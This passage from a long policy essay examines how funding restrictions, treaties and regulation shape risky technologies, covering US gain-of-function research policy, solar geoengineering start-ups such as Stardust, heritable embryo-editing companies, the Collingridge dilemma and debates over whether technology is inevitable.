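Esvelt favours an international treaty modelled on the nuclear test ban. Countries would agree not to carry out the handful of experiments that can show a virus to be pandemic-capable, and not to spread the results. Research on vaccines and treatments would continue. He compares these experiments to nuclear tests because both turn a suspected weapon into one that other people take seriously.

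In 2021 Esvelt thought there was a strong argument that the Biological Weapons Convention already obliged countries to block this research. A year later he preferred a new, narrower agreement, because the convention also encourages the fullest possible exchange of information for peaceful purposes and has no way to verify compliance.

Verification would remain difficult because a laboratory experiment, unlike a nuclear explosion, can't be detected from far away. Esvelt regards this as tolerable because the treaty is meant for reputable scientists, who would obey it but would publish openly without it. The treaty would be much less useful against a government that joined in bad faith, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

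### What American restrictions have stopped

The United States has restricted gain-of-function research in several ways since 2014. The Obama administration first paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and the pause lasted until the government introduced a review system in 2017 (Reason, 2025).

The pause stopped federal money for some of the most contentious experiments, but it didn't apply to research with private or foreign money. It also didn't end virus hunting. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) spent more than a decade, starting in 2009, trying to identify pandemic-capable viruses. It is unclear how much of the paused work moved abroad, since nobody seems to have studied the pause as closely as economists studied the stem cell policy. The field was already international, and one of the two bird flu projects that had started the dispute was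 Dutch.

The 2017 system allowed the research to resume if it passed a review. It guided only the funding decisions of the health department, which includes the NIH, and did not cover other agencies' programmes. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, complained to the Senate that the agencies funding high-risk research "currently regulate themselves". A department that has already decided a field is worth supporting is unlikely to review it as strictly as others would.

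Esvelt's opinion article *Manipulating viruses and risking pandemics is too dangerous. It's time to stop* describes purportedly leaked documents from 2018 in which researchers sought $14.2 million to find and engineer coronaviruses related to SARS. They didn't get the money. The proposal included preliminary data from the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which shows that such collaborations already crossed borders. An American funder's refusal can end a joint project, but the foreign partner may continue its own research.

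USAID's DEEP VZN programme, announced in 2021, was meant to collect and study unknown animal viruses around the world. The agency quietly terminated the $125 million programme in 2023 amid safety fears, according to a report in the BMJ that Esvelt cites. This removed a large public source of money for predicting which viruses could cause pandemics, but other funders could still pay for similar work. It is hard to tell whether any did, because a grant for collecting animal viruses may look much the same whether its purpose is surveillance or prediction.

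### The order of May 2025 and the policy that followed

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. The order also suspended federally funded research that might turn out to be dangerous. In June, the NIH announced it would terminate funding for dangerous gain-of-function work "effective immediately" and gave researchers until the end of the month to report whether their grants complied (Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*).

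The White House missed its own deadline for the new policy, and the suspension continued. As in the stem cell case, the uncertainty alone may have led some scientists to abandon work that the final rules would have allowed.

The new rules arrived in July 2026. The table summarises the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Life sciences research | Federal funding |
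|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | prohibited |
| Research that could become dangerous gain-of-function research | allowed if an independent review finds that it does not meet the definition |
| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | prohibited |
| Other research abroad that could pose a threat, where oversight may be inadequate | allowed only after a risk assessment |
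| Purely computational research | allowed unless it involves a country, institution or individual of concern |

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces oversight based mainly on a list of pathogens with a judgement about what the research could lead to. A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms, so the National Science Foundation, which once supported work toward them, could no longer fund making one.

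Privately funded research remains legal, and the people who wrote the policy acknowledge that stopping it would require a new statute. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, first introduced in 2024, would create an independent board, but it too mainly covers federal funding. The new policy still puts some pressure on privately funded work. Universities that receive federal life sciences funding must report each year to the government, their largest funder, any such research they do with other money. By contrast, stem cell scientists could satisfy the Bush administration by keeping a separate laboratory for privately funded work.

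American money can no longer support this work abroad either, but other governments can still fund it. They may have more reason to do so if they think the United States has given up a useful field, though it is too early to know whether they will. Ending American funding for a foreign laboratory also reduces American influence over its safety, which matters if the laboratory continues the work.

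The definition covers research that makes an agent more dangerous in certain ways or recreates an extinct one. It does not clearly cover identifying a natural virus that could already cause a pandemic, which is the subject of Esvelt's arithmetic. Someone who accepted his argument would want a separate rule for research that identifies such viruses.

Critics of gain-of-function research have mostly welcomed the change. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praised its treatment of grey areas, since no list can anticipate everything research might produce. But infectious disease and biosafety experts worry that the limits will weaken preparations for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Both groups could be right, because a broad definition covers more of the dangerous projects but also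 more of the useful ones.

The policy's effect will depend largely on how agencies apply it. They have up to 180 days to write guidance, although CIDRAP reports that implementation is planned for mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place, so it still applied to researchers in early October 2026. At that time, the NIH was also consulting on a separate draft policy that would extend its laboratory safety rules to all biohazards.

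Agency heads can still ask for an expedited review of research that might be dangerous if they think its benefits exceed its risks and it is critical to national security or the response to a declared emergency. The ban on dangerous research remains in place, but officials who want the work can press for a quick decision when it is hardest to be cautious. Government demand could revive some research that the policy has suspended.

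### Prestige as a reward

A scientist can gain a great deal from this research even if nobody can sell it. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that controversy can help a paper get into *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*, the journals that do most for a biologist's career. He hadn't seen any similarly strong incentive in the other direction. According to NTD, Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long criticised gain-of-function research, told senators that scientists did it because it was "fast, easy, fundable, and publishable". He thought scientists would always follow those incentives and never regulate themselves effectively.

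This probably understates how many of these scientists sincerely want to prevent pandemics. But prestige can influence sincere scientists too. If two projects seem equally useful and one is much more likely to lead to a famous paper, an ambitious researcher has a good reason to choose that one.

Prestige also gives researchers who lose a grant a reason to look for other funding. Funders can make this less likely by offering them other worthwhile work. Esvelt suggested moving money from prediction to early warning systems run by the same programmes. Going by Myers's results, this would be cheaper than getting the researchers to change fields.

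Journals can also reduce the reward. Esvelt wants the editors of leading journals to jointly promise never to knowingly publish research that someone could misuse to catastrophic effect, and to uphold one another's rejections. Without the second promise, an author could keep submitting a paper until one editor accepted it, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. The 2026 policy is much weaker, since it only suggests that editors consider stricter review.

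Refusing publication has less effect on researchers who work in secret or can post their results online. It mainly influences people who want recognition from other scientists, but according to Esvelt's argument, those are the people most likely to identify a pandemic-capable virus.

### Methods from profitable research

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher who helped develop the principle of differential technology development, thinks gain-of-function research is only a small part of the problem. Scientists working on gene therapies, cancer treatments and vaccines also alter viruses, usually to carry a treatment into the body. Some of their methods might also work on dangerous viruses, which Sandbrink calls *transfer risk*. He told the podcast Hear This Idea that the Soviet weapons programme had done something similar by deliberately developing methods on a harmless virus.

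A gene therapy can earn its developer a large income, so companies will pay for the methods whatever public funders decide. They also want methods that work on many viruses, because these have more uses and are worth more to their owners. But a method that works on many viruses is also more likely to work on a dangerous one.

A ban on the obvious projects doesn't cover this research. The 2026 policy does not restrict private funding or prohibit the development of essential medical products, and few people would want to stop gene therapy anyway. The mirror ribosome presented the same difficulty.

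Transfer risk only partly undermines Esvelt's argument. People who know how to alter viruses may still lack trustworthy evidence that a particular one would spread, and restricting research to identify pandemic-capable viruses would still withhold that evidence. But better methods make the work easier to attempt, so more governments and laboratories could do it. Biological AI models may also eventually reduce the need for laboratory evidence.

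Many of the scientists involved have never thought of their field as a security concern, but warning them publicly has the same drawback as it did with mirror life. Esvelt said he and Sandbrink often debated whether to give a public warning, and he doubted anyone could delay these methods for very long. He would rather have outside security experts review a funder's plans before it invites proposals, when changing direction is easy and there is nothing dangerous to publicise. Such reviews would help with publicly funded medical research but not with a company's own projects.

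### Buying time for defences

Esvelt doesn't expect any restriction to last forever. He told 80,000 Hours that in most plausible futures, people eventually learn to build agents that could bring down today's civilisation. He wants to delay that knowledge until the world can detect and contain a pandemic, however it starts.

He proposes detecting new viruses as they spread by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and other samples, without looking for any particular virus. He also wants reliable protective equipment for essential workers and lighting that kills airborne germs without harming people. Vaccines would help, but he thinks a virus released in several airports could spread faster than anyone could distribute them. He would move the money now spent on prediction to faster outbreak responses. Communities at high risk would sequence a new virus within a day of detecting an epidemic,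 and have 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of a trial vaccine within ten days.

None of these defences requires knowing in advance which virus will cause the next pandemic. They would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they would be worth funding even if Esvelt's estimate of deliberate release were far too high.

As an invented example, suppose the defences need 15 years, and without a restriction there is a 10% chance each year that somebody credibly identifies a pandemic-capable virus. The chance that the defences come first is about 21%. If a restriction cuts the annual chance of identification to 3%, the chance that the defences come first rises to 63%. A restriction that only reduces the risk can therefore be worth having if governments use the time to build the defences. If the defences took 50 years, the same restriction would leave only a 22% chance that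 they came first. Withdrawing research funding doesn't build defences such as detection systems, so a government that relies on Esvelt's argument to do so also has to pay for them.

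## How private investors take up research that public funders avoid

Research that depends on a few funders can become market-driven. For years, solar geoengineering and heritable genome editing received little public money, and scientists strongly disapproved of both. Companies in both fields have since raised tens of millions of dollars. A refusal that might have stopped the work early on has much less effect once investors expect a return, so anyone relying on a field having few funders needs to know what could attract more.

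### Solar geoengineering without a buyer

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known method is stratospheric aerosol injection, which spreads fine particles high in the atmosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. According to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), it could start to lower global temperatures within months. But the cooling would be uneven, and rainfall would change in ways that climate models predict poorly. If countries did this for decades and then stopped suddenly, the warming the particles had masked would arrive very fast.

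AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of cooling the climate at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost, a developer would break even by collecting 1% of the value. No firm could count on collecting that much, because people would benefit from a cooler climate whether or not they paid. But the same case study estimates that large countries would each gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, so one of them could pay the whole direct cost and still gain more than it spent. The cost estimates exclude any damage from side effects.

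AI Impacts says no large country had tried it because governments didn't know whether the risks were small, and opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups kept anyone from finding out. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the end of the taboo on the subject to 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

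Funding for solar geoengineering research was slow to arrive. Salata Institute's *Funding for solar geoengineering from 2008 to 2018* shows that government funding peaked in 2014 and then fell, while private funding began to rise in 2016, largely because of a new research programme at Harvard. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts only $19.1 million worldwide from 2011 to 2015, or less than $4 million a year.

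Small experiments also failed to get started. The best known was Harvard's SCoPEx, which would have released a small amount of reflective particles from a balloon and measured what they did. The Harvard Crimson reported that the team planned a first flight over Kiruna, Sweden, in June 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people of the region, objected that the plan would "constitute a real moral hazard", meaning that hope of a technical fix could weaken efforts to cut emissions. The Swedish Space Corporation suspended the flight. The Salata Institute's *An Update on SCoPEx* records that the researchers had stopped work by August 2023 and that their leader, Frank Keutsch, later gave up the experiment.

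SCoPEx had funding, including from Bill Gates, but failed because the people who controlled the launch site withdrew their permission. Something similar happened in 2024 in Alameda, California, where researchers were spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that residents complained nobody had consulted them, and that the test soon ended.

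Meanwhile, hundreds of researchers had signed a proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. The proposal called for an end to public funding of research in the field, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Ending public funding alone would not have affected what came next.

### The companies arrive

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust Solutions in 2023 to develop reflective particles and the equipment to disperse and monitor them. Awz Ventures, an investment firm with ties to defence agencies, provided $15 million that year. In October 2025 Stardust announced another $60 million in funding. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) names Chris Sacca's Lowercarbon Capital as the lead investor, along with Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, and the former Facebook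 executive Matt Cohler. Stardust says it is not affiliated with the Israeli government.

The $75 million is 28% of all the money SRM360 could find for the field up to the end of 2025. Philanthropists had provided $102 million by then, governments $87.5 million and commercial investors $77.5 million. These totals are approximate. In November 2026 SRM360 revised its data slightly after finding that it had counted about $9.1 million of German funding that mostly paid for other work.

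Stardust expects governments to be its customers. That removes the obstacle in the market test, because a government can tax everyone who benefits and use the money to pay the developer. Investors don't need to think a sale is likely. If success would bring them $5 billion in ten years and failure would bring nothing, they would need only a 4% chance of success to earn an average of 10% a year on $75 million. Venture investors usually want a higher return, but even at 25% a year they would need only about a 14% chance. The $5 billion is hypothetical, but it is small compared with AI Impacts' estimate of the annual gain to one large country.

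Stardust aims to have a system ready for deployment by 2030, according to Peterson and Nicholson (2025) in *SRM Governance Horizons*. In March 2026 it was planning outdoor tests for as early as April. Critics including Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, thought it was moving far too quickly and disclosing too little about its materials, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Co-founder Yanai Yedvab told Marcus that it would be "irresponsible not to do the work now". He fears that governments will decide in a decade that they need the technology and find that nobody has finished the research.

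A much smaller American company, Make Sunsets, releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits" online. Buyers get almost none of the cooling they pay for, so their payments are closer to donations than to market purchases. The company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

Public money returned too, mostly in Britain. In May 2025 the government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced the projects in a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. Five of them include outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes the work as "transparent, public-good research" and mentions the arrival of venture capital when explaining why the programme is needed. The campaigners behind the non-use agreement called the programme a "folly". According to SRM360's *What's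 New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*, Britain accounts for 94% of the government money committed to the field from 2026 onwards, while the United States has committed less than $400,000.

By late 2026 solar geoengineering had become much more respectable. In October more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, organised by Renaissance Philanthropy, which refuses to fund mirror organisms. Hiar (2026) reported in *Derrière les portes closes, la politique de géo-ingénierie solaire se déplace* that, according to two former government insiders, American and European policymakers were considering the technology but were not ready to say so publicly. No government appears to have agreed to buy it.

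There were still few binding rules. The UN Environment Assembly had considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. Parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have agreed to something close to a moratorium on large-scale use, but it does not explicitly prohibit small commercial tests. In the United States, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills against climate or weather intervention in a single session, and only one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have bans, but a company can work elsewhere.

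### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. With this technology, unlike solar geoengineering, the parents who want the treatment would pay for it themselves, and a clinic can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. A developer could therefore capture a good share of the value, but safety problems, law and scientific disapproval kept companies away.

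American law limits embryo editing at two stages. Federal money cannot pay for laboratory research that destroys embryos. Congress also attaches a condition to the Food and Drug Administration's budget that forbids the agency to consider experiments intended to produce gene-edited babies. A company can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, but it cannot legally use them to start a pregnancy.

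In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies, using the editing tool CRISPR to try to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Scientists and others around the world called for a moratorium, and the World Health Organization described such editing as irresponsible, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). After the experiment, it was too late to prevent the capability altogether because it already existed in a crude and unsafe form, but it was still unclear whether anyone would make it reliable enough to sell.

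Several companies now intend to try. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a gathering of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, organised partly to get investors talking to companies. Reports that year identified Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups with ambitions in the field. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York.

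Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised about $30 million. Its backers include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, his partner Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*. The companies say they want to eliminate inherited disease and claim that a treatment could cost as little as $5,000 if the law changed.

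Critics question the companies' aims and how fast they are moving. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, worries that Origin is giving people false hope and that a mistake would set the field back. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are "really in the business of embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement". His suspicion has some economic basis. Many couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened and choose an unaffected one, so fewer people need editing to avoid it. Far more parents might pay for an advantage in height or intelligence, if editing could ever provide one.

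The companies reply that they are being careful. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says it is doing only preclinical research and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering a trial. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says she has no interest in enhancement and promises independent oversight. She argues that it would be unethical not to pursue the technology if it proves safe. She accepts that safety must come first, so she disagrees with people who want a moratorium mainly about who should gather the evidence and whether anyone should prepare for clinical use in the meantime.

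### What makes investors interested

Costs fall as people learn, and a falling cost can change a technology's class without any new demand. Suppose a project costs $500 million today and the cost halves every two years. After *t* years it costs

500 × (½)^(*t*/2) million dollars

If a project costs $500 million today and the cost halves every two years, it will cost $125 million after four years, about $31 million after eight and about $16 million after ten. A company that expects the project to earn $20 million has no reason to invest until just over nine years have passed. If it expects $40 million instead, it has a reason to invest two years earlier, because the cost has to halve one less time. The rate of decline matters even more. If the cost halved only every five years, the $20 million project would take about 23 years to become worthwhile.

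Restricting the use of a technology can slow the fall in its cost. AI Impacts notes that technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, and that nuclear plants did so until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number built. Such restrictions work poorly when the savings come from another field. Doctors want better gene editors for treating patients, so the tools for editing embryos keep improving even if nobody edits an embryo. Newer techniques such as base editing and prime editing are already more accurate than the CRISPR methods of 2018.

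Useful by-products can also fund some of the research directly. Origin tests its editors on cells carrying a mutation for breast cancer as well as on embryos. An editor that repaired such mutations safely might become an ordinary medicine, and its sales could support the embryo work. Solar geoengineering has fewer obvious by-products, although aircraft and instruments that work in the stratosphere are useful for other research, and Harvard expected to reuse the SCoPEx platform this way.

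The prospect of a government buyer probably did more than any fall in cost to draw private investors to solar geoengineering. Its estimated cost was already tiny compared with the benefit. As temperatures kept rising and the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C slipped out of reach, investors came to believe a government might pay for it. Investors who have bet on a future government buyer also have a reason to persuade governments to buy.

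Some rich people will pay for research without expecting any return. The Simons Foundation and the Quadrature Climate Foundation have each spent or promised $50 million on solar geoengineering, more than any government except Britain's. Mulherin said he invested in Preventive because he was interested in research that helps people avoid disease. Work paid for by donors who want no income is still funding-dependent, but each new donor adds to the number of funders who would all have to refuse in order to stop it. Donors can also pay for the early, unprofitable years, so that investors receive a technology that is nearly ready.

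An investor can also be an embryo donor and a possible customer, as Nicole and Asaf Ezra are. Their family carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer, and they invested in Origin and gave it three of their embryos for research. A search for conventional funders would probably have missed them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

These changes worsen the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to control, people don't know enough about its effects to tell whether to restrict it. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

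The decision to restrict a technology now or wait can depend on the initial estimate of how likely it is to turn out badly. As an invented example, suppose a technology will do 100 units of harm if it turns out badly and 40 units of good if it turns out well. A restriction today has a 60% chance of stopping it. In ten years, once investors have arrived, a restriction would have only a 20% chance, but everyone would know whether the technology had turned out well or badly. Restricting it now is better if the chance of a bad outcome is above 37.5%, and waiting is better if the chance is lower.

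A government could do better than either by restricting the technology now and lifting the restriction later if the evidence is favourable. But if nobody gathers that evidence while the restriction is in force, it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. For example, opponents of solar geoengineering experiments said that nobody had shown the technology to be safe, but the evidence was missing partly because they had opposed small experiments.

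How serious this is depends on whether people can study the risks without developing the capability. Immunologists can test mirror-image molecules without making a mirror bacterium. Climate models and records of volcanic eruptions provide much evidence about solar geoengineering, but they cannot fully show how a particular particle behaves in the stratosphere. In embryo editing, safety research and product development are nearly the same, because a company has to show that its editor works accurately before it can sell anything.

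Scientists have the most influence early on, when only a few of them understand the subject. AI Impacts points out that policymakers tend to defer to what looks like the official scientific view, and that a few prestigious people can shift it. Scientists can therefore restrain a field with little effort, but the restraint is fragile, as the journal editor demonstrated in 2006.

### Did withholding public money help?

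Public funders' reluctance probably delayed research on solar geoengineering. The field survived on a few million dollars a year for a long time, and the SCoPEx experiment never released any particles. Climate scientists' disapproval led to both the shortage of money and other opposition, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the delay. Some governments may also have seen little reason to fund the research while they still hoped to control warming by cutting emissions.

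Scarce public research may have made the field more attractive to Stardust's investors. If public laboratories had already tested a suitable particle and published how to make it, a government could have used it without buying from anyone. Arrow argued that information is hard to sell once people have it for free, so withholding public money for research can increase the share of the value that a later company captures. The effect may be small here, since Stardust's founders say they acted out of alarm about warming, and ARIA's open research could still reduce it.

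The private projects are less accountable so far, though the difference is a matter of degree.

| Project | Main source of money | Outside oversight | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx | philanthropy | an advisory committee | the committee published its final report |
| ARIA's programme | British government | an independent committee of experts | ARIA promises transparent research |
| Stardust | venture investors | no equivalent public committee reported | had not disclosed its particle, according to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* |
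| Preventive | wealthy individuals and other investors | none reported | promises to publish all results |
| Origin Genomics | private investors, including a patient's family | promised by its founder | promises transparency |

Harvard's experiment was the most closely supervised of the early ones and also the easiest to stop, because Harvard asked for advice, announced its plans and chose a launch site whose owner listened to objections. A private company that keeps its plans quiet gives opponents less to object to. If campaigners mainly stop organizations that consult them, the research that continues will tend to be done without consultation.

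The rules on genome editing have probably done more good. Eight years after He's announcement, Origin was still at what Tie called "the very first step", getting its editor into cells. The law is only part of the reason, because editing embryos safely is also difficult. But a company that cannot sell its product in the largest medical market has a weaker case to make to investors, and He's prison sentence is a strong warning to individual scientists.

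However, the budget rider prevents the regulator with the most relevant expertise from examining the companies' plans, and it gives the companies a reason to consider working abroad. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Alta Charo, the legal scholar who warned about vague moratoriums on mirror life, told NPR she fears "genome-editing tourism". A rule that let the agency review and refuse applications would keep the ban on unsafe use while giving officials a much better idea of what the companies are doing. People who oppose editing on principle would object that a review process implies eventual approval.

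Governments made little use of the roughly two decades after the taboo on solar geoengineering broke. They still have no agreed procedure for deciding whether a company may test a particle or sell a cooling service. They also had a clear warning about genome editing in 2018, but private investors entered both fields before the rules were ready.

### Signs that a field is changing class

Investors usually leave traces before they bring a technology to market. Both fields showed several.

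| Sign | Solar geoengineering | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with money comes into view | Stardust plans to sell to governments | affected families invest in Origin |
| Investors join the donors | commercial money reached 29% of the total by the end of 2025 | Preventive raised about $30 million |
| Results become private property | proprietary particles and a patent held by Make Sunsets | proprietary gene editors |
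| Companies try to change the rules or avoid them | no clear case yet | Origin hopes to persuade Congress, and Preventive has reportedly considered the Emirates |
| Respectable people soften their opposition | some environmental groups call for more research | some bioethicists think editing could one day be ethical |

No single sign of demand is conclusive. Make Sunsets' patent shows little about demand because, according to Geoengineering Monitor, the company lets others use it without paying royalties. A company's failure is also weak evidence that demand is lacking. Manhattan Genomics closed because of a quarrel, and its co-founder was soon running another company with much the same aim. The amount of money and the kind of customer are more informative than the number of start-ups.

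Cost is worth tracking separately because it can change without any announcement. Each year, a funder could ask a few specialists to estimate the cheapest credible route to the capability, then compare that cost with the size of an ordinary venture investment. If the cost halves every two years, a six-year-old estimate is eight times too high.

It also helps to decide in advance what would trigger a new assessment. A sensible trigger might be the first investment that is large compared with the field's past funding. Stardust's first $15 million, in 2023, was almost as much as the world spent on solar geoengineering between 2011 and 2015. Anyone who knew of that investment had about two years to respond before the company raised four times as much.

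## Restricting technologies that the market rewards

Once investors expect to profit from a technology, a restriction has to overcome that incentive. Governments have kept profitable technologies out of whole countries and pushed industries to replace others, which counts against some people's view that no restriction can work for long. But it is very hard to find a clear case where a restriction kept a strongly wanted capability from existing at all.

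### The claim that technology is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make an unusually strong version of the case against restriction in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future of civilisation "to a first approximation", so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now, and bans will only cause delays. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the evidence carefully.

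Much of that evidence comes from inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that isolated civilisations developed many of the same things, including irrigation, writing and bureaucratic states. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that people find it soon after it becomes possible.

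Sociologists have made this argument for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They held that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* In 1961 Robert Merton went further and suggested that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought that even when history records only one discoverer, someone else would eventually have found the same thing.

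Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support, but he later qualified his claim. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Merton warned that if funders support only one project or very few, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

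When more teams work on a problem, it is more likely that someone solves it and that several teams do so independently. If each team has an independent 10% chance of success within ten years, then with thirty teams there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds and an 82% chance that two or more do. With three teams, those chances fall to 27% and 3%. Lists of simultaneous inventions therefore come mostly from crowded fields. They are good evidence about incentive-driven invention, which attracts many developers, but poor evidence about research that only a few funders would support.

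### What simultaneous invention can prove

Simultaneous invention shows that stopping one inventor achieves little. If Bell had given up, Gray could have introduced nearly the same telephone. But the two men lived in the same economy, drew on the same science and could expect the same reward. Even people working separately can share an influence. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*.

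A restriction might change something that all the inventors depend on, such as the price buyers will pay. We can't learn from lists of simultaneous inventions whether such a change would stop the inventors, because the people on those lists worked while the conditions they shared were still in place.

Inventions also don't always arrive soon after they become possible. An Asterisk article about a database of more than 1,550 technologies gives the example of the hourglass, which seems to date from the fourteenth century, more than a thousand years after people began blowing glass. Sandberg uses the term "sleeping beauties" for known ideas that wait a long time for the right investment or effort. One was the semaphore, a way of sending visual signals over long distances.

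Drago replies to the essay in *Technocalvinism* with other examples. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed carts themselves. The Romans made a very durable concrete whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years. Drago also has an interest in the dispute, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, an AI company whose products are meant to help people compete with automation.

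The effects of an invention also depend on where it appears. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful to them than it later was in Europe because they had to cast type for thousands of characters. A delay of several centuries matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do about a technology now, even if, as Barnett and colleagues could answer, all these technologies spread in the end.

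Drago's most important objection is that nothing could prove the essay wrong. A defender can count any technology that arrives as evidence for the theory, and can explain any that doesn't by saying that it offered no decisive advantage or that its time has not yet come. Drago also points out that the essay starts with a claim about technology in general and later narrows it to technologies that offer quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.

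The narrower claim is more plausible, and people could test it by listing the qualifying technologies in advance. But it leaves out most of what companies develop. A drug or a household appliance can earn a good profit without giving a country an overwhelming advantage over its rivals. Even if the narrower claim is true, restrictions on ordinary profitable products might still work.

Other critics of the essay argue that a few people at decisive moments can change the course of history. This argument is more convincing for wars and political crises than for profitable technologies, where another developer can usually take over. Drago also asks why a company would need to recruit people to bring about something inevitable. Barnett and colleagues' answer is that people can still choose whether to hasten the outcome. By the same reasoning, people can also choose to slow it down. Someone who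 needs ten years to build a safeguard could therefore accept most of the essay and still support a restriction.

### What happened to restricted technologies

The cases that people cite in this debate had very different results.

| Technology | Capability | Use | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | already existed | fell short of its potential in many countries | France accepted it much more readily than Italy |
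| Chlorofluorocarbons | already existed | industry moved to substitutes | governments agreed on a worldwide phase-out |
| Strong encryption | already existed | became widespread | software spread around the world |
| Recreational drugs | already existed | remains widespread | illegal producers supply many countries |
| Human reproductive cloning | no confirmed birth | none known | most countries ban it |

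In the first four cases, the capability existed before the main restrictions, so the restrictions could not have prevented it. These cases are evidence about whether governments can limit the use of a technology that people already know how to make. Only cloning could be a case where restrictions prevented a capability from being developed.

Nuclear power shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades. Italy banned it. In the United States, safety oversight made plants about ten times more expensive to build, according to AI Impacts. It estimates that such restrictions sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and cause thousands of deaths a year. Regulators had little reason to relax the rules, because the public would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for cheap power or cleaner air.

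Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because people could use coal, oil, gas or hydroelectricity instead. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful. Their comparison also shows that the success of a restriction depends on the alternatives, which governments can improve. Much of the benefit of nuclear power also goes to people who breathe cleaner air rather than to plant owners, so companies had less reason to fight the restrictions than the total benefit suggests.

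The history of reactor design also casts doubt on the idea that there is usually one efficient solution. Gans cites research showing that heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light-water reactors, so private companies invested in the same design for power stations. That design then improved while the alternatives fell behind. An early customer strongly influenced which design prevailed, and switching to another became more expensive as the leading design advanced.

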